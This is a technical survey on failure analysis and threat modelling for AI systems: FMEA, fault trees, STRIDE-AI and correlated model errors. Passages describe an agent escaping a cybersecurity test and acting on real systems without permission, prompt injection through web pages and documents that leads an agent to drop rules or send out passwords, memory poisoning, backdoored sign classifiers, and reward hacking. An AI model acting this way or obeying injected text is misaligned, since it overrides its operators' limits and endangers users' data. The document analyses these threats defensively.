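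The biggest weakness is that "partial function" covers every misread speed limit, however serious the consequences. If the module reads 60 km/h as 50, the driver may be mildly annoyed. If it reads 60 as 120, the car may speed up dangerously, and if it reads 120 as 60 on a motorway, the car may brake hard in fast traffic. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy* itself cites drivers' complaints about harsh braking after misread signs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) addresses this by using FMEA to rank individual misreadings across different driving scenarios.

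That level of detail quickly produces a long worksheet. A classifier with ten possible speed limits can confuse them in 10 × 9 = 90 ways, before the analyst considers weather or type of road. The analyst could shorten the worksheet by grouping the misreadings by what the car would do, such as speeding up a lot or braking hard. Campean and colleagues advise against considering failure modes and effects at the same time, because it can bias the judgement of the effects. With 90 rows, though, most teams would probably accept some bias to get a worksheet they can finish.

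In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki developed CFMEA, a version of FMEA for classifiers, and applied it to a driving case study. The method identifies failure modes and levels of risk in the perception models of self-driving cars, according to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). A separate version for classifiers does not fit well with the view in the 2017 paper, which Salay co-wrote, that learned components need no different failure analysis.

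After listing the wrong outputs, a team still has to identify their causes. Burton's table for a pedestrian detector, for example, gives poor generalisation as a possible cause of incorrect classification and more balanced training data as a possible remedy. Burton also recommends starting from particular failures found during validation and tracing them to their causes. A team that does both can add failures it had not thought of, such as a cluster of missed pedestrians who were all using wheelchairs.

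### Generative models and agents

A pedestrian detector has one narrow function, but an AI agent might search a company's files, write a plan, remember earlier conversations and send payments, so its failures are harder to list. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes an AI-FMEA that sorts an agent's failures into four levels.

The first level covers failures of technical components, such as a model that gives a wrong prediction or a database that stops responding. The second is the operational loop in which the agent observes, plans and acts. An agent can fail at this level even if each output looks plausible, for instance by choosing the wrong tool or retrying forever. The third level, conduct, covers actions the agent has no authority to take. The fourth covers networks of agents and how people govern them.

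One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that escapes from a cybersecurity test. It finds a route out to the internet (level 1), continues past the test's boundary (level 2), affects real systems without permission (level 3), and exposes weak oversight of the test (level 4). The levels help a team ask different questions about the incident, but they are not clean categories. Finding the route out counts as a "component failure", even though the agent may have been working very well. The table of failure modes also assigns several rows to more than one level, so two teams could easily classify the same event differently.

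Here are four of its twelve rows, slightly simplified.

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 1 | New users, sensors or policies | More errors on a fixed set of check cases | Monitor inputs; re-test; handle doubtful cases cautiously |
| Unsound reasoning | 1–2 | Invented premises; forgotten constraints | Repeated runs contradict each other | Check the reasoning before the agent acts; let it abstain or ask a person |
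| Poisoned or outdated memory | 2 | The store never removes old entries or resolves conflicts | The agent keeps repeating unsupported claims | Filter new entries; let old ones expire |
| Information loss between agents | 4 | Agents pass on free-form summaries | Important facts disappear along the way | Fixed formats; attached source passages; fewer handoffs |

Information loss can be serious even when each agent is fairly reliable. Suppose five agents work on a patient's case in sequence, and the patient's file mentions a penicillin allergy. If each agent has a 95% chance of passing this on, the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Adding an agent to check the result may help less than expected. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. An agent that receives only the final summary also can't detect that the allergy is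 missing.

In the row on unsound reasoning, Pan and colleagues treat a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, because an agent that was right by luck may be wrong next time. An agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and asks for help has succeeded. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can make up a fluent explanation after reaching its answer, so a team that checks only the written reasoning could approve an unsound process or reject a sound one.

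The table has no columns for effects, severity, occurrence or detection, so it is closer to a checklist than to a complete FMEA. A team would have to add the effects itself, and an agent's permissions determine what effects its failures can have. The same invented premise might lead one agent to spoil a draft email and another to delete a company's database.

### A complete worksheet row

The detector that misses wheelchair users can show how the function and process analyses fit into one row. The ratings are illustrative.

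| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Pedestrian detector: reports every person in the car's path |
| Failure mode | Does not report people in wheelchairs |
| Effect | Car hits a person without braking |
| Severity (S) | 10 |
| Cause | The data request did not mention wheelchairs, so the training images contain almost none |
| Occurrence (O) | 3 |
| Current controls | Accuracy test on images held back from the same collection |
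| Detection (D) | 9 |
| RPN | 270 |
| Action | Collect and label images of wheelchair users, retrain the model, and report their miss rate separately |
| Owner and deadline | Data team; before road trials |

The failure mode comes from the detector's function, and the cause comes from the first step of the pipeline. The detection rating is poor because the test images came from the same incomplete request as the training images. Unlike "improve the model", the action is specific enough for someone to carry out. The separate miss rate would show whether it worked.

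The text in the row is more useful than the numbers. According to a June 2026 article in The Robot Report, a trade publication, the RPN is the core issue when engineers apply FMEA to AI-driven systems. Multiplying the ratings to get the RPN is questionable in any FMEA, but for a learned model it is often unclear what the ratings should be. The Action Priority table in the AIAG and VDA handbook doesn't solve this problem, because it uses the same three ratings.

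### How often does it happen?

In a factory, an occurrence rating can reflect the share of parts that come out defective. A training pipeline may produce one model that goes into every car. The gap in the data request happened once and affected all of them. One team could therefore rate occurrence 10, because every car has the weakness. Another could rate it 2, because a wheelchair user is rarely in the car's path. With the other ratings unchanged, the first team's RPN would be 900 and the second's 180.

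The lower rating also depends on where people drive the car. A pedestrian in a wheelchair may be a rare input nationally but a common one on a particular route, such as the road outside a rehabilitation hospital. Wheelchair users face nearly all of the risk because the input is present every time they cross a road, and a single rating for the average pedestrian hides this.

Records from use can help set occurrence ratings, but only if they include how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues analysed California reports of disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58. But Waymo had driven much further, so its rate was lower, at 0.083 per thousand miles compared with 0.593 for Zoox. Occurrence ratings based on the counts alone would have wrongly treated disengagements as more frequent at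 Waymo.

Such a rating can also become outdated. Cruise's disengagement rate fell by about 7% a month over the same period, which would more than halve it in a year. Even these rates measure risk only indirectly, because a disengagement is not a crash and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. For agents, the equivalent of mileage might be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Public collections of agent incidents rarely include either, so they can show what goes wrong but not how often.

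### Will anyone notice?

When a detector misses a pedestrian, its output shows a clear road and looks normal, like the clean report on a missed tumour in the hospital example.

A model's confidence score, which developers often suggest using as a warning, works if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A classifier that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong answers, so it provides no warning. Pan and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability of a score to separate successes from failures, and a monitor needs discrimination. A missed pedestrian is even harder to catch this way, because if the detector reports no object, there may be no score to check.

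The detection column also combines two questions: whether tests will reveal the weakness before the car goes on sale, and whether the car will detect an error while driving. A test with many wheelchair users might reveal the weakness very reliably, but it would not help a driver whose car already has the faulty model. The AIAG and VDA handbook has a supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response, where a team can address the second question separately. Both questions matter for a learned model because testing will never cover every input.

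Severity is harder to rate for an agent than for a brake. Suppose that 999 of an agent's unauthorised actions cost $10 each and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,010, far from the cost of any of them. If the team rated the worst case, almost every failure of a powerful agent would get a 10, the highest rating, and the severity column would no longer help them set priorities. Splitting the FMEA row by the action the agent can take, such as "drafts a payment" and "sends a payment", keeps the ratings meaningful. It also points to a remedy, since the company could require a person to approve payments.

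### Have these methods been validated?

Most of the evidence consists of examples. Campean and colleagues describe their speed limit case as "preliminary validation", and it shows that the categories can be applied to a system with an AI component. They expect "early function" to reduce disagreement, but this is untested because they did not ask separate teams to classify the same failures. Pan and colleagues' case studies illustrate statistical models of failures, and none tests whether the AI-FMEA table helps a team find more hazards.

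The ML FMEA has had more practical use. The 2025 paper acknowledged that the method still needed a proof of concept, and by the time of the webinar Torc had been trying it on one of its own models for several months. The 2026 applications go further, but the published abstract does not mention a comparison with an ordinary FMEA or a measure of agreement between teams.

If two teams started from the same pre-filled template, most of their rows would match even if neither had thought about the model. A fair test of agreement would compare only the rows they added and the ratings they gave, particularly for occurrence. Agreement still wouldn't show that the teams were right, because both could overlook the same group, such as wheelchair users.

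Failures found in use would be a better check. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that after a failure in the field, a team should check whether the template covered the cause and update it if needed. If the team also kept a dated copy of the worksheet from before release, it could count how many later failures were already listed and see whether they had received high ratings. Companies could collect this evidence at little extra cost, but they would have to publish the failures that their worksheets missed.

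## How are the assets of an AI system analysed for attack and failure?

A pedestrian detector might miss people in wheelchairs because a data team forgot to request images of them, or because someone deliberately deleted those images. An FMEA of the training pipeline can record both causes, but its prompts mostly concern mistakes. Security analysts ask what an attacker might want to steal, change or disable, so they start by listing the system's assets.

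ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines an asset in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) as anything that has value to a person or organisation and therefore needs protection. It sorts the assets of AI systems into six categories. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, use the same six, which might look like this for the braking car:

| Category | Examples | What could go wrong |
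|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw recordings, labelled images, validation data | Someone changes the labels |
| Models | Learning algorithm, hyperparameters, weights, trained model | A competitor copies the model by querying it |
| Actors | Data scientists, labelling staff | An employee corrupts a data set by accident |
| Processes | Collecting, labelling and cleaning data | The team lets test images into the training set |
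| Tools | The software library that trains the model | Someone tampers with the library's code |
| Artefacts | Model architecture, hardware design, descriptions of data formats | The design gives away details that help an attacker |

If hand-written code replaced the model, the car would still have developers, requirements and a hardware design, but no training labels, hyperparameters or validation data, which exist only when a system learns.

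The assets of an AI system can fail in ways that ordinary software can't. For example, developers often stop training when the error on the validation data starts to rise, a sign that the model may be memorising its training examples. Mauri and Damiani point out that changing a single validation item may cause a false rise and end training too early. The model would then be worse even though nobody had changed its code or training data.

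### STRIDE-AI, step by step

Mauri and Damiani's method, STRIDE-AI, combines an FMEA of each asset with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Microsoft developed for ordinary software. They tried it on a system from the EU research project TOREADOR that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Sensors at each station send readings to a data logger, which signs them digitally. The energy company adds labels on its own platform and streams the labelled data to the TOREADOR platform, which trains the model. Staff use the predictions to repair parts before they break.

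Here is how the method applies to the labelled training data.

1. **List the functions.** The people responsible for the asset write down what it is for and what it must not do. Labelled data give the learning algorithm examples with the right answers attached.
2. **Link functions that depend on one another.** These labels are useful only if the sensor readings are genuine and the company's platform attaches the right label to each one.
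3. **Identify failure modes, causes and effects.** Labelled data fail if enough items are missing, enough false items get in, or enough labels are wrong. If someone labels failing equipment as healthy, the model may learn to ignore the signs of failure, and staff won't make the repair.
4. **Map the failure modes to threats.** A security analyst decides which security property each failure would violate, and which threat corresponds to it.

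Mauri and Damiani's tables of assets list the failure modes but not their effects. A team has to work out the effects itself before it can rate severity.

The fourth step uses these pairs of threats and properties. The examples are illustrative.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An attacker poses as the energy company and sends false training data |
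| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker changes the labels |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone changes the labels and deletes the record of it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider works out from the model what the training data contained |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker adds so many random examples that the model becomes useless |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A user who may only view predictions gains the right to change training data |

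Some of these properties need new definitions for machine learning. An ordinary server is available if it responds, but Mauri and Damiani call a model available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise.

They define confidentiality by comparing two models. Let f be the training set and e one of its entries. The first model, F, trains on f. The second, F′, trains on

f − {e} + {r}

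where r is a random entry that replaces e. The training set is confidential if an observer can learn no more about e from F than from F′. A model that answers by finding the most similar training example and copying its label fails this test completely, because it has to carry the whole training set with it.

For labelled data, Mauri and Damiani list only the properties authenticity and integrity, and therefore only the threats spoofing and tampering. But in the same row they describe attackers who add random samples until no model can learn anything useful, an attack they say targets availability. A team that copied only the list of properties would leave out denial of service.

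The mapping also varies between Mauri and Damiani's own papers. *STRIDE-AI* (2021) lists integrity and non-repudiation as the properties to protect for the solar system's model parameters and hyperparameters. Their general table of 2022 instead lists confidentiality, availability and authorisation for both assets. Some variation between applications is reasonable, but the integrity of the weights seems to matter in all of them.

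The solar case is more convincing when it gets to specific vulnerabilities. The analyst draws a threat tree, which resembles a fault tree with an attacker's actions at the bottom. Simplified, the one for tampering with the training data is:

```
Attacker tampers with the training data
└── OR
    ├── Adds false data
    └── Changes the labels on real data
```

The analyst can delete the first branch because the data loggers sign their readings, so false readings would lack a valid signature. The second branch stays because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed. An analyst who noted only that "the data are signed" would miss this gap. The company could fix it by signing the labels as well.

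For the trained model, Mauri and Damiani describe an attacker with access to the platform who moves the calculations from a GPU to a slower processor. This doubles the delay, so the predictions arrive out of date. Hand-written code would be open to the same attack, so the threats to an AI asset are not always specific to AI.

Finally, they score three of the threats with DREAD, another Microsoft method, which averages five ratings.

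| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

Tampering with the training data could do the most damage but ranks below slowing the model down. Averaging ordinal ratings has much the same problem as multiplying them to get a risk priority number. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and use them only for a quick preliminary assessment. Teams that combine DREAD with FMEA also need to avoid confusing discoverability with detection. A high discoverability score means that attackers are likely to find a weakness, whereas a high detection score in an FMEA means that a failure is likely to go undetected.

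### Intentional and unintentional failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides failures by whether an adversary causes them. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which someone tries to make a model give wrong answers, extract private data or steal the algorithm, and six unintentional ones, including reward hacking, distribution shift and incomplete testing.

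By their count, seven of the eleven attacks break no conventional rule about access. A security review that only checked who could log in would miss the attacks in two experiments they describe. In one, researchers contaminated the training data of a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. When malicious records made up 8% of the data, the recommended dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. In the other, researchers copied a credit-scoring model in under ten minutes by sending it 1,150 legitimate queries.

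Siva Kumar and colleagues' definition of an unintentional failure is less helpful: the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This fits a car that earns its reward by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, but their list also includes networks that fail on tilted or noisy images, whose outputs are incorrect. Asking only whether an adversary was involved works better.

In an FMEA, the distinction between accident and attack belongs in the column for causes, since a tired employee and a saboteur can both label a pedestrian as background. ENISA lists some of its 74 threats under more than one heading because they can be accidental or deliberate. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in their AI-FMEA alongside failures that originate in data, models, tools and people.

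The cause still matters, because a control that works against accidents may not work against attackers. Suppose a team rechecks a random 1% of its labels. If careless staff got 5,000 labels wrong, the check would find about 50 of them, and the team would know it had a problem. An attacker who knew which images mattered might change only 50 labels. The check would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of finding at least one of them.

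### Scoring an adversary

An occurrence rating is based on the assumption that a failure's past frequency helps predict its future frequency. This is reasonable for mechanical failures such as a seized bearing, but less so for attacks, because an attacker can wait until a failure will do the most harm.

Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a street-sign classifier that researchers built with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that made it read a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign had a particular sticker on it. If such a sticker appeared by chance on one stop sign in a million, a team that knew this rate would give the failure the lowest occurrence rating. But an attacker who knows about the flaw can put the sticker on a stop sign at a busy junction, where it could affect every passing car that uses the classifier.

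A correct failure rate can be used to estimate how long an attacker will take to find a failure, but not how often the system will fail under attack. If a model fails on one input in a million, and an attacker can test 10,000 random inputs an hour, the attacker will find a failure in about 100 hours on average and can then use the same input repeatedly. Attackers also respond to defences, so blocking one route can make another more likely.

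In Microsoft's guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell teams to assume that someone has already poisoned their training data, then ask how they would notice and recover. They rate poisoning aimed at particular outputs as critical and indiscriminate poisoning as important, but don't give either a likelihood score.

This is sensible for deciding whether a system can recover, but if many threats are critical, it gives a team with a limited budget little help in choosing which to address first. One option is to replace the occurrence rating with an estimate of how much access, skill and time the attack requires, which is close to exploitability in DREAD. The team can test that estimate by attempting the attack. It should also date the estimate, because an attack that takes an expert weeks can become easy once someone publishes a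 tool for it.

### ThreatFinderAI

Listing every asset and looking up its threats by hand is slow. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates much of this work. The user draws a diagram of the system from a set of 72 ready-made symbols, each representing a type of AI asset. The tool reads the assets from the diagram, finds matching threats in published catalogues, and suggests countermeasures. The user still has to draw the system correctly and decide which threats are relevant.

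To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts in security and data science first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. They worked without the tool and found 44 threats. Seven other people then analysed the same platform with the tool. None of them reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, and only two had practical experience with AI.

The experts judged that four of the seven participants had identified all the relevant threats: the two data scientists, one of the two participants with degrees in software systems, and a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI. The paper's summary of the experiment overstates this result by saying that participants found all potential threats.

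Participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them, because ThreatFinderAI's catalogue of 96 threats includes all 44 that the experts had found. This made the task easier than it sounds, though it is still impressive that a pharmacist could do it. Someone who accepted every suggestion could have matched the experts' list while adding dozens of irrelevant threats, and von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant ones each person kept. The experiment also had no comparison group working without the tool. It shows that a good catalogue can help beginners, but not that they would find a threat the catalogue lacks.

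In a second trial, a legal advice company considered using a language model to draft objection letters. The company chose to focus mainly on keeping customer data confidential, and the tool narrowed ten assets to four. The analysis then set aside the case files, which came from an outside supplier, as not directly critical to the company.

The integrity of an apparently unimportant asset can affect the confidentiality of the most important one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that documents can contain instructions aimed at the AI system that reads them. If a model had access to two customers' details, a doctored case file might cause it to put one customer's details in the other's letter.

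ThreatFinderAI also estimates financial losses, using experts' guesses about how often each incident will happen and what it will cost. For the legal company, they guessed that it would lose customers between zero and five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. After 100,000 simulations, the middle estimate was about 1.8 million francs. The midpoints of the guesses would give 2.5 × 300,000, or 750,000 francs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Von der Assen and colleagues accept that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because there is too little data on AI risks.

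### Threats that spread between assets

Senior and Taylor, in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments* (2025), deal more directly with links between assets. They are extending Spyderisk, a risk assessment tool for computer systems and the equipment they control, to cover machine learning. The tool's rules describe how a problem with one asset causes a problem with the next. In their main example, training data lose their integrity, which makes the training algorithm unreliable. The algorithm then produces incorrect model parameters, which make the model unreliable, and its predictions become inaccurate.

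The user first sets how far to trust each component, and Spyderisk then calculates how likely each later threat is. It raises a threat's likelihood only if it finds a cause that is more likely than the current one. An OR gate in a fault tree instead combines the chances of all the causes. If ten independent causes each had a 1% chance of happening, the most likely one would have a chance of 1%, but the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Spyderisk could therefore understate a threat that has many unlikely causes.

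The example's one control is to validate the model and catch the incorrect parameters. This might detect badly corrupted data, but probably not a backdoor. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that a backdoored model can do well even on data its user held back for validation. An analyst who marked the chain as blocked would be wrong about that attack. Senior and Taylor describe their work as initial, and have so far concentrated on accuracy and fairness.

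### Prompts, memory and tools

An AI agent has assets that a pedestrian detector lacks. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), which describes a security layer for agents, lists five kinds: hidden instructions such as the system prompt, the ability to use tools, configuration files, secrets such as passwords, and security records. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software that runs agents under set policies, adds the agent's memory, the user's files, outside services and the accuracy of tool outputs.

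Most of these would also be assets in ordinary software, but text can change what an agent does with them. The failures below are illustrative.

| Asset | Accidental failure | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An update leaves out a safety rule | Text on a web page persuades the agent to ignore the rule |
| Memory | The agent saves a wrong conclusion and reuses it | A user plants a false record that affects other users |
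| Permission to send email | The agent attaches the wrong file | Text in a document makes the agent send out a password |
| Security records | The disk fills up and recording stops | An attacker deletes the evidence |

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who is an ordinary user and can only send the agent messages, not read or edit its memory directly. The agent may store false information from those messages and use it in a later conversation with a different user. An FMEA that looked at one conversation at a time would miss the resulting harm.

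Listing assets one by one also misses dangerous combinations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and another that sends email. Each is harmless alone, but together they can leak confidential documents. An agent with 5 tools has 10 possible pairs, and one with 20 has 190, not counting longer sequences.

Analysing every pair may be impractical, but removing permissions is easier. The survey of language model vulnerabilities recommends giving an agent only the tools that its current task needs. An agent summarising a contract doesn't need to send email. Without that permission it can't leak the contract by email, so analysts don't have to estimate how often an attacker will try this.

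Neither *OpenClaw PRISM* nor *Agentao* lists training data or model weights among its assets. This is understandable, since a company that runs an agent often rents the model from another firm and can't inspect how that firm trained it. Mauri and Damiani warn that the organisation using a system may not be able to reach much of what an attacker could target. The company can analyse its own prompts, memory and permissions, but it would need the model's provider to analyse the rest.

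## Can a fault tree give a probability when one of its events is a model error?

The fault tree for the braking car's hardware gave a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ that the car would fail to brake when it had to. That calculation used a known failure rate for each part and assumed that the camera and the radar fail independently. Now suppose the two events under the AND gate are misses by two learned detectors, A and B, each with its own working camera. The same calculation still gives a probability, but its reliability depends on how often the detectors miss the same obstacles and on whether a model's errors have a rate at all.

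### Two detectors that miss the same pedestrians

Suppose 10% of demands come at night. Each detector misses an obstacle with probability 0.0091 at night and 0.0001 by day, so its overall miss rate is

0.1 × 0.0091 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.001.

If an analyst multiplies the two overall rates, the chance that both detectors miss is 10⁻⁶. But this averages over day and night before multiplying, which is the wrong order. The rates have to be multiplied within each condition first:

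P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.0091² + 0.9 × 0.0001² ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁶.

The result is about eight times higher, even though the detectors are independent of each other both at night and by day. If A has missed an obstacle, there is a 91% chance that it is night, when B is also much worse than usual. B's chance of missing it too is therefore 0.0083 rather than 0.001.

An analyst who has thought of darkness can put it in the tree:

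```
Neither detector reports the obstacle
└── OR
    ├── AND
    │   ├── It is night (0.1)
    │   ├── Detector A misses (0.0091)
    │   └── Detector B misses (0.0091)
    └── AND
        ├── It is day (0.9)
        ├── Detector A misses (0.0001)
        └── Detector B misses (0.0001)
```

This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of and measured. Suppose neither detector's training images included anyone in a wheelchair, both detectors always miss wheelchair users, and these people account for 1 demand in 10,000. Each detector can still have an overall miss rate of 1 in 1,000, so testing it alone would show nothing unusual. But about a tenth of A's misses are now ones that B is certain to share, which gives

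P(both miss) ≈ 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴,

a hundred times the figure for independent detectors.

Darkness and missing training images are common causes of failure, like a power supply that feeds two sensors. The wiring diagram shows the power supply but not the common causes of model errors, so the analyst has to ask whether the detectors share training images, labelling instructions or an earlier network that both teams adapted. Even if the teams share none of these, they may photograph similar streets where wheelchair users are rare, so both training sets may contain few of them.

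### How often do models fail together?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a useful approximation for two models that each fail with a small probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With p = 0.001, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failure eleven times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

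Gottschalk and colleagues measured far higher correlations between the errors of paired small networks, which they trained to recognise handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. Adding a penalty during training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

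These networks were wrong on 9% to 34% of the images, so their correlations may not apply to a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. Still, the table below shows how a correlation of 0.6 would change the result for the braking car, with the actuator's failure probability kept at 10⁻⁶.

| Assumption about the two detectors | P(both miss) | The car fails to brake once in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 demands |
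| Independent within day and night | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 108,000 demands |
| B shares a tenth of A's misses | 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 demands |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,700 demands |

In the last row, the second detector catches only about 40% of the obstacles that the first one misses.

Language models also tend to fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If the two failed equally often, each failed on about 95% of the missions where the other did. The handoff could explain some of this, since the second agent depends on what it receives. But giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, so sharing a model was part of the cause. When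 the models differed, whether they came from the same company made no significant difference.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An AND gate needs the probability that both models are wrong, which the 60% figure doesn't give. The figure matters more for a system that accepts an answer whenever two models agree, because about 60% of their joint errors would pass that check.

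Numerical estimates have the same problem. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of small models making rough estimates of quantities. At that level, 30 models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. These correlations describe the size and direction of errors, so an analyst can't use them directly in the formula for missed obstacles.

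Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving the correlation between two detectors is low enough takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that its pair fails less than once in a million demands, a carmaker would need about 3 million independent demands without a failure. If the detectors were independent, the carmaker could test each one separately and multiply their miss rates. Showing at the same confidence that one detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take only about 3,000 independent demands without a miss.

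### Can a systematic failure have a rate?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to any use of FMEA and fault trees on AI, because the random failures of hardware, whose rates engineers have measured, differ from the systematic failures of software. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and that trying to would not reveal the underlying design problems. Khlaaf adds that methods focused on defective parts miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

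*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of AI reliability on what counts as a failure, the environment, and a measure of time, which can be miles driven or the number of times the system calls a model. None of these requires the model itself to behave randomly, which weakens the argument that systematic failures can't have a rate.

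Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the mathematics. A trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Its probability of failure is

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

where P(x) is the probability of meeting that input. The randomness is in the inputs. In the same way, lorries may hit a low bridge at a fairly steady rate although its height never changes.

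This answers the objection about rates, but the rate depends on both the model and its environment. As with the detector sold in northern Norway, moving the braking car to a place where half of its demands come at night would raise each detector's miss rate, here from 0.001 to 0.0046. The chance that both miss would rise from 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. Anyone who quotes the first figure has to say which roads and hours it covers.

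Khlaaf would probably agree with that last point, since the paper's main proposal is to write down the conditions in which an AI system should work before assessing its risks. One of its examples even gives a likelihood, between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, for harmful bias in a language model's output, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Hong and colleagues treat the training data as part of the environment, so an object absent from that data lies outside the intended environment. By that rule, a developer who forgot to collect images of wheelchair users could exclude every missed wheelchair user from the failure rate. Developers should instead base the definition of the environment on the roads where the car will drive.

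Khlaaf's other argument, that a rate does little to reveal design problems, is much stronger. An engineer can't learn from a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 that the training data lacked wheelchairs. This is a good reason not to draw the model as a single box marked "detector fails", but it is a weaker objection to a tree that divides the misses by cause or condition, as the day and night tree does.

### An aircraft fault tree with a learned detector

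Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center added a basic event for a learned detector's insufficient performance to the fault tree of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Aviation fault trees normally include only hardware failures and leave out software errors. Pai justified adding the event with the definition of failure probability above.

The tree allows a missed sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The detector examines 12 successive images, and ordinary software confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. The system therefore misses the sign if the detector fails on seven or more images. If the images were independent and the detector missed the sign in 10% of them, this would happen with probability

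P(at least 7 misses in 12) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is comfortably within the limit. Pai therefore set the requirement at no more than 10% of images.

The images are not independent, because they come from the same camera approaching the same sign. The detector might miss every faded sign and no others, just as a pedestrian detector might miss a wheelchair user in every frame. If a tenth of the signs are faded, the detector meets the requirement for single images, but the whole system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

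Pai accepts that the independence assumption is false and uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify that the detector meets them. Verification needs real image sequences, and the whole component has to meet the original limit. The fault tree is therefore useful for dividing a safety target among parts, but its probabilities should not be read as predictions.

By Pai's calculation, estimating even the rate for single images to within 0.012 requires at least 26,393 independent images, and successive frames of a video don't count as independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends that analysts also state how uncertain their estimates are for reliable perception components, because these components fail so rarely.

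A fixed probability goes out of date when the inputs change. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system that compares incoming data with the training data. The system passes the result to a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it, so the estimated risk can change during operation. The paper demonstrates the system on a simulated convoy of vehicles that read traffic signs, but not on real roads, where inputs change in messier ways.

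### What a record of failures can show

Real records show both why a failure rate is useful and why treating the failures as random can mislead. The California records that Pan and colleagues used to compare Waymo with Zoox contain 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) from 2017 to 2019. Pan and colleagues also asked whether each company's rate per mile was changing. For each company and month, they modelled the expected number of disengagements as

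expected events = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

where t is the month. A negative β means that the rate is falling.

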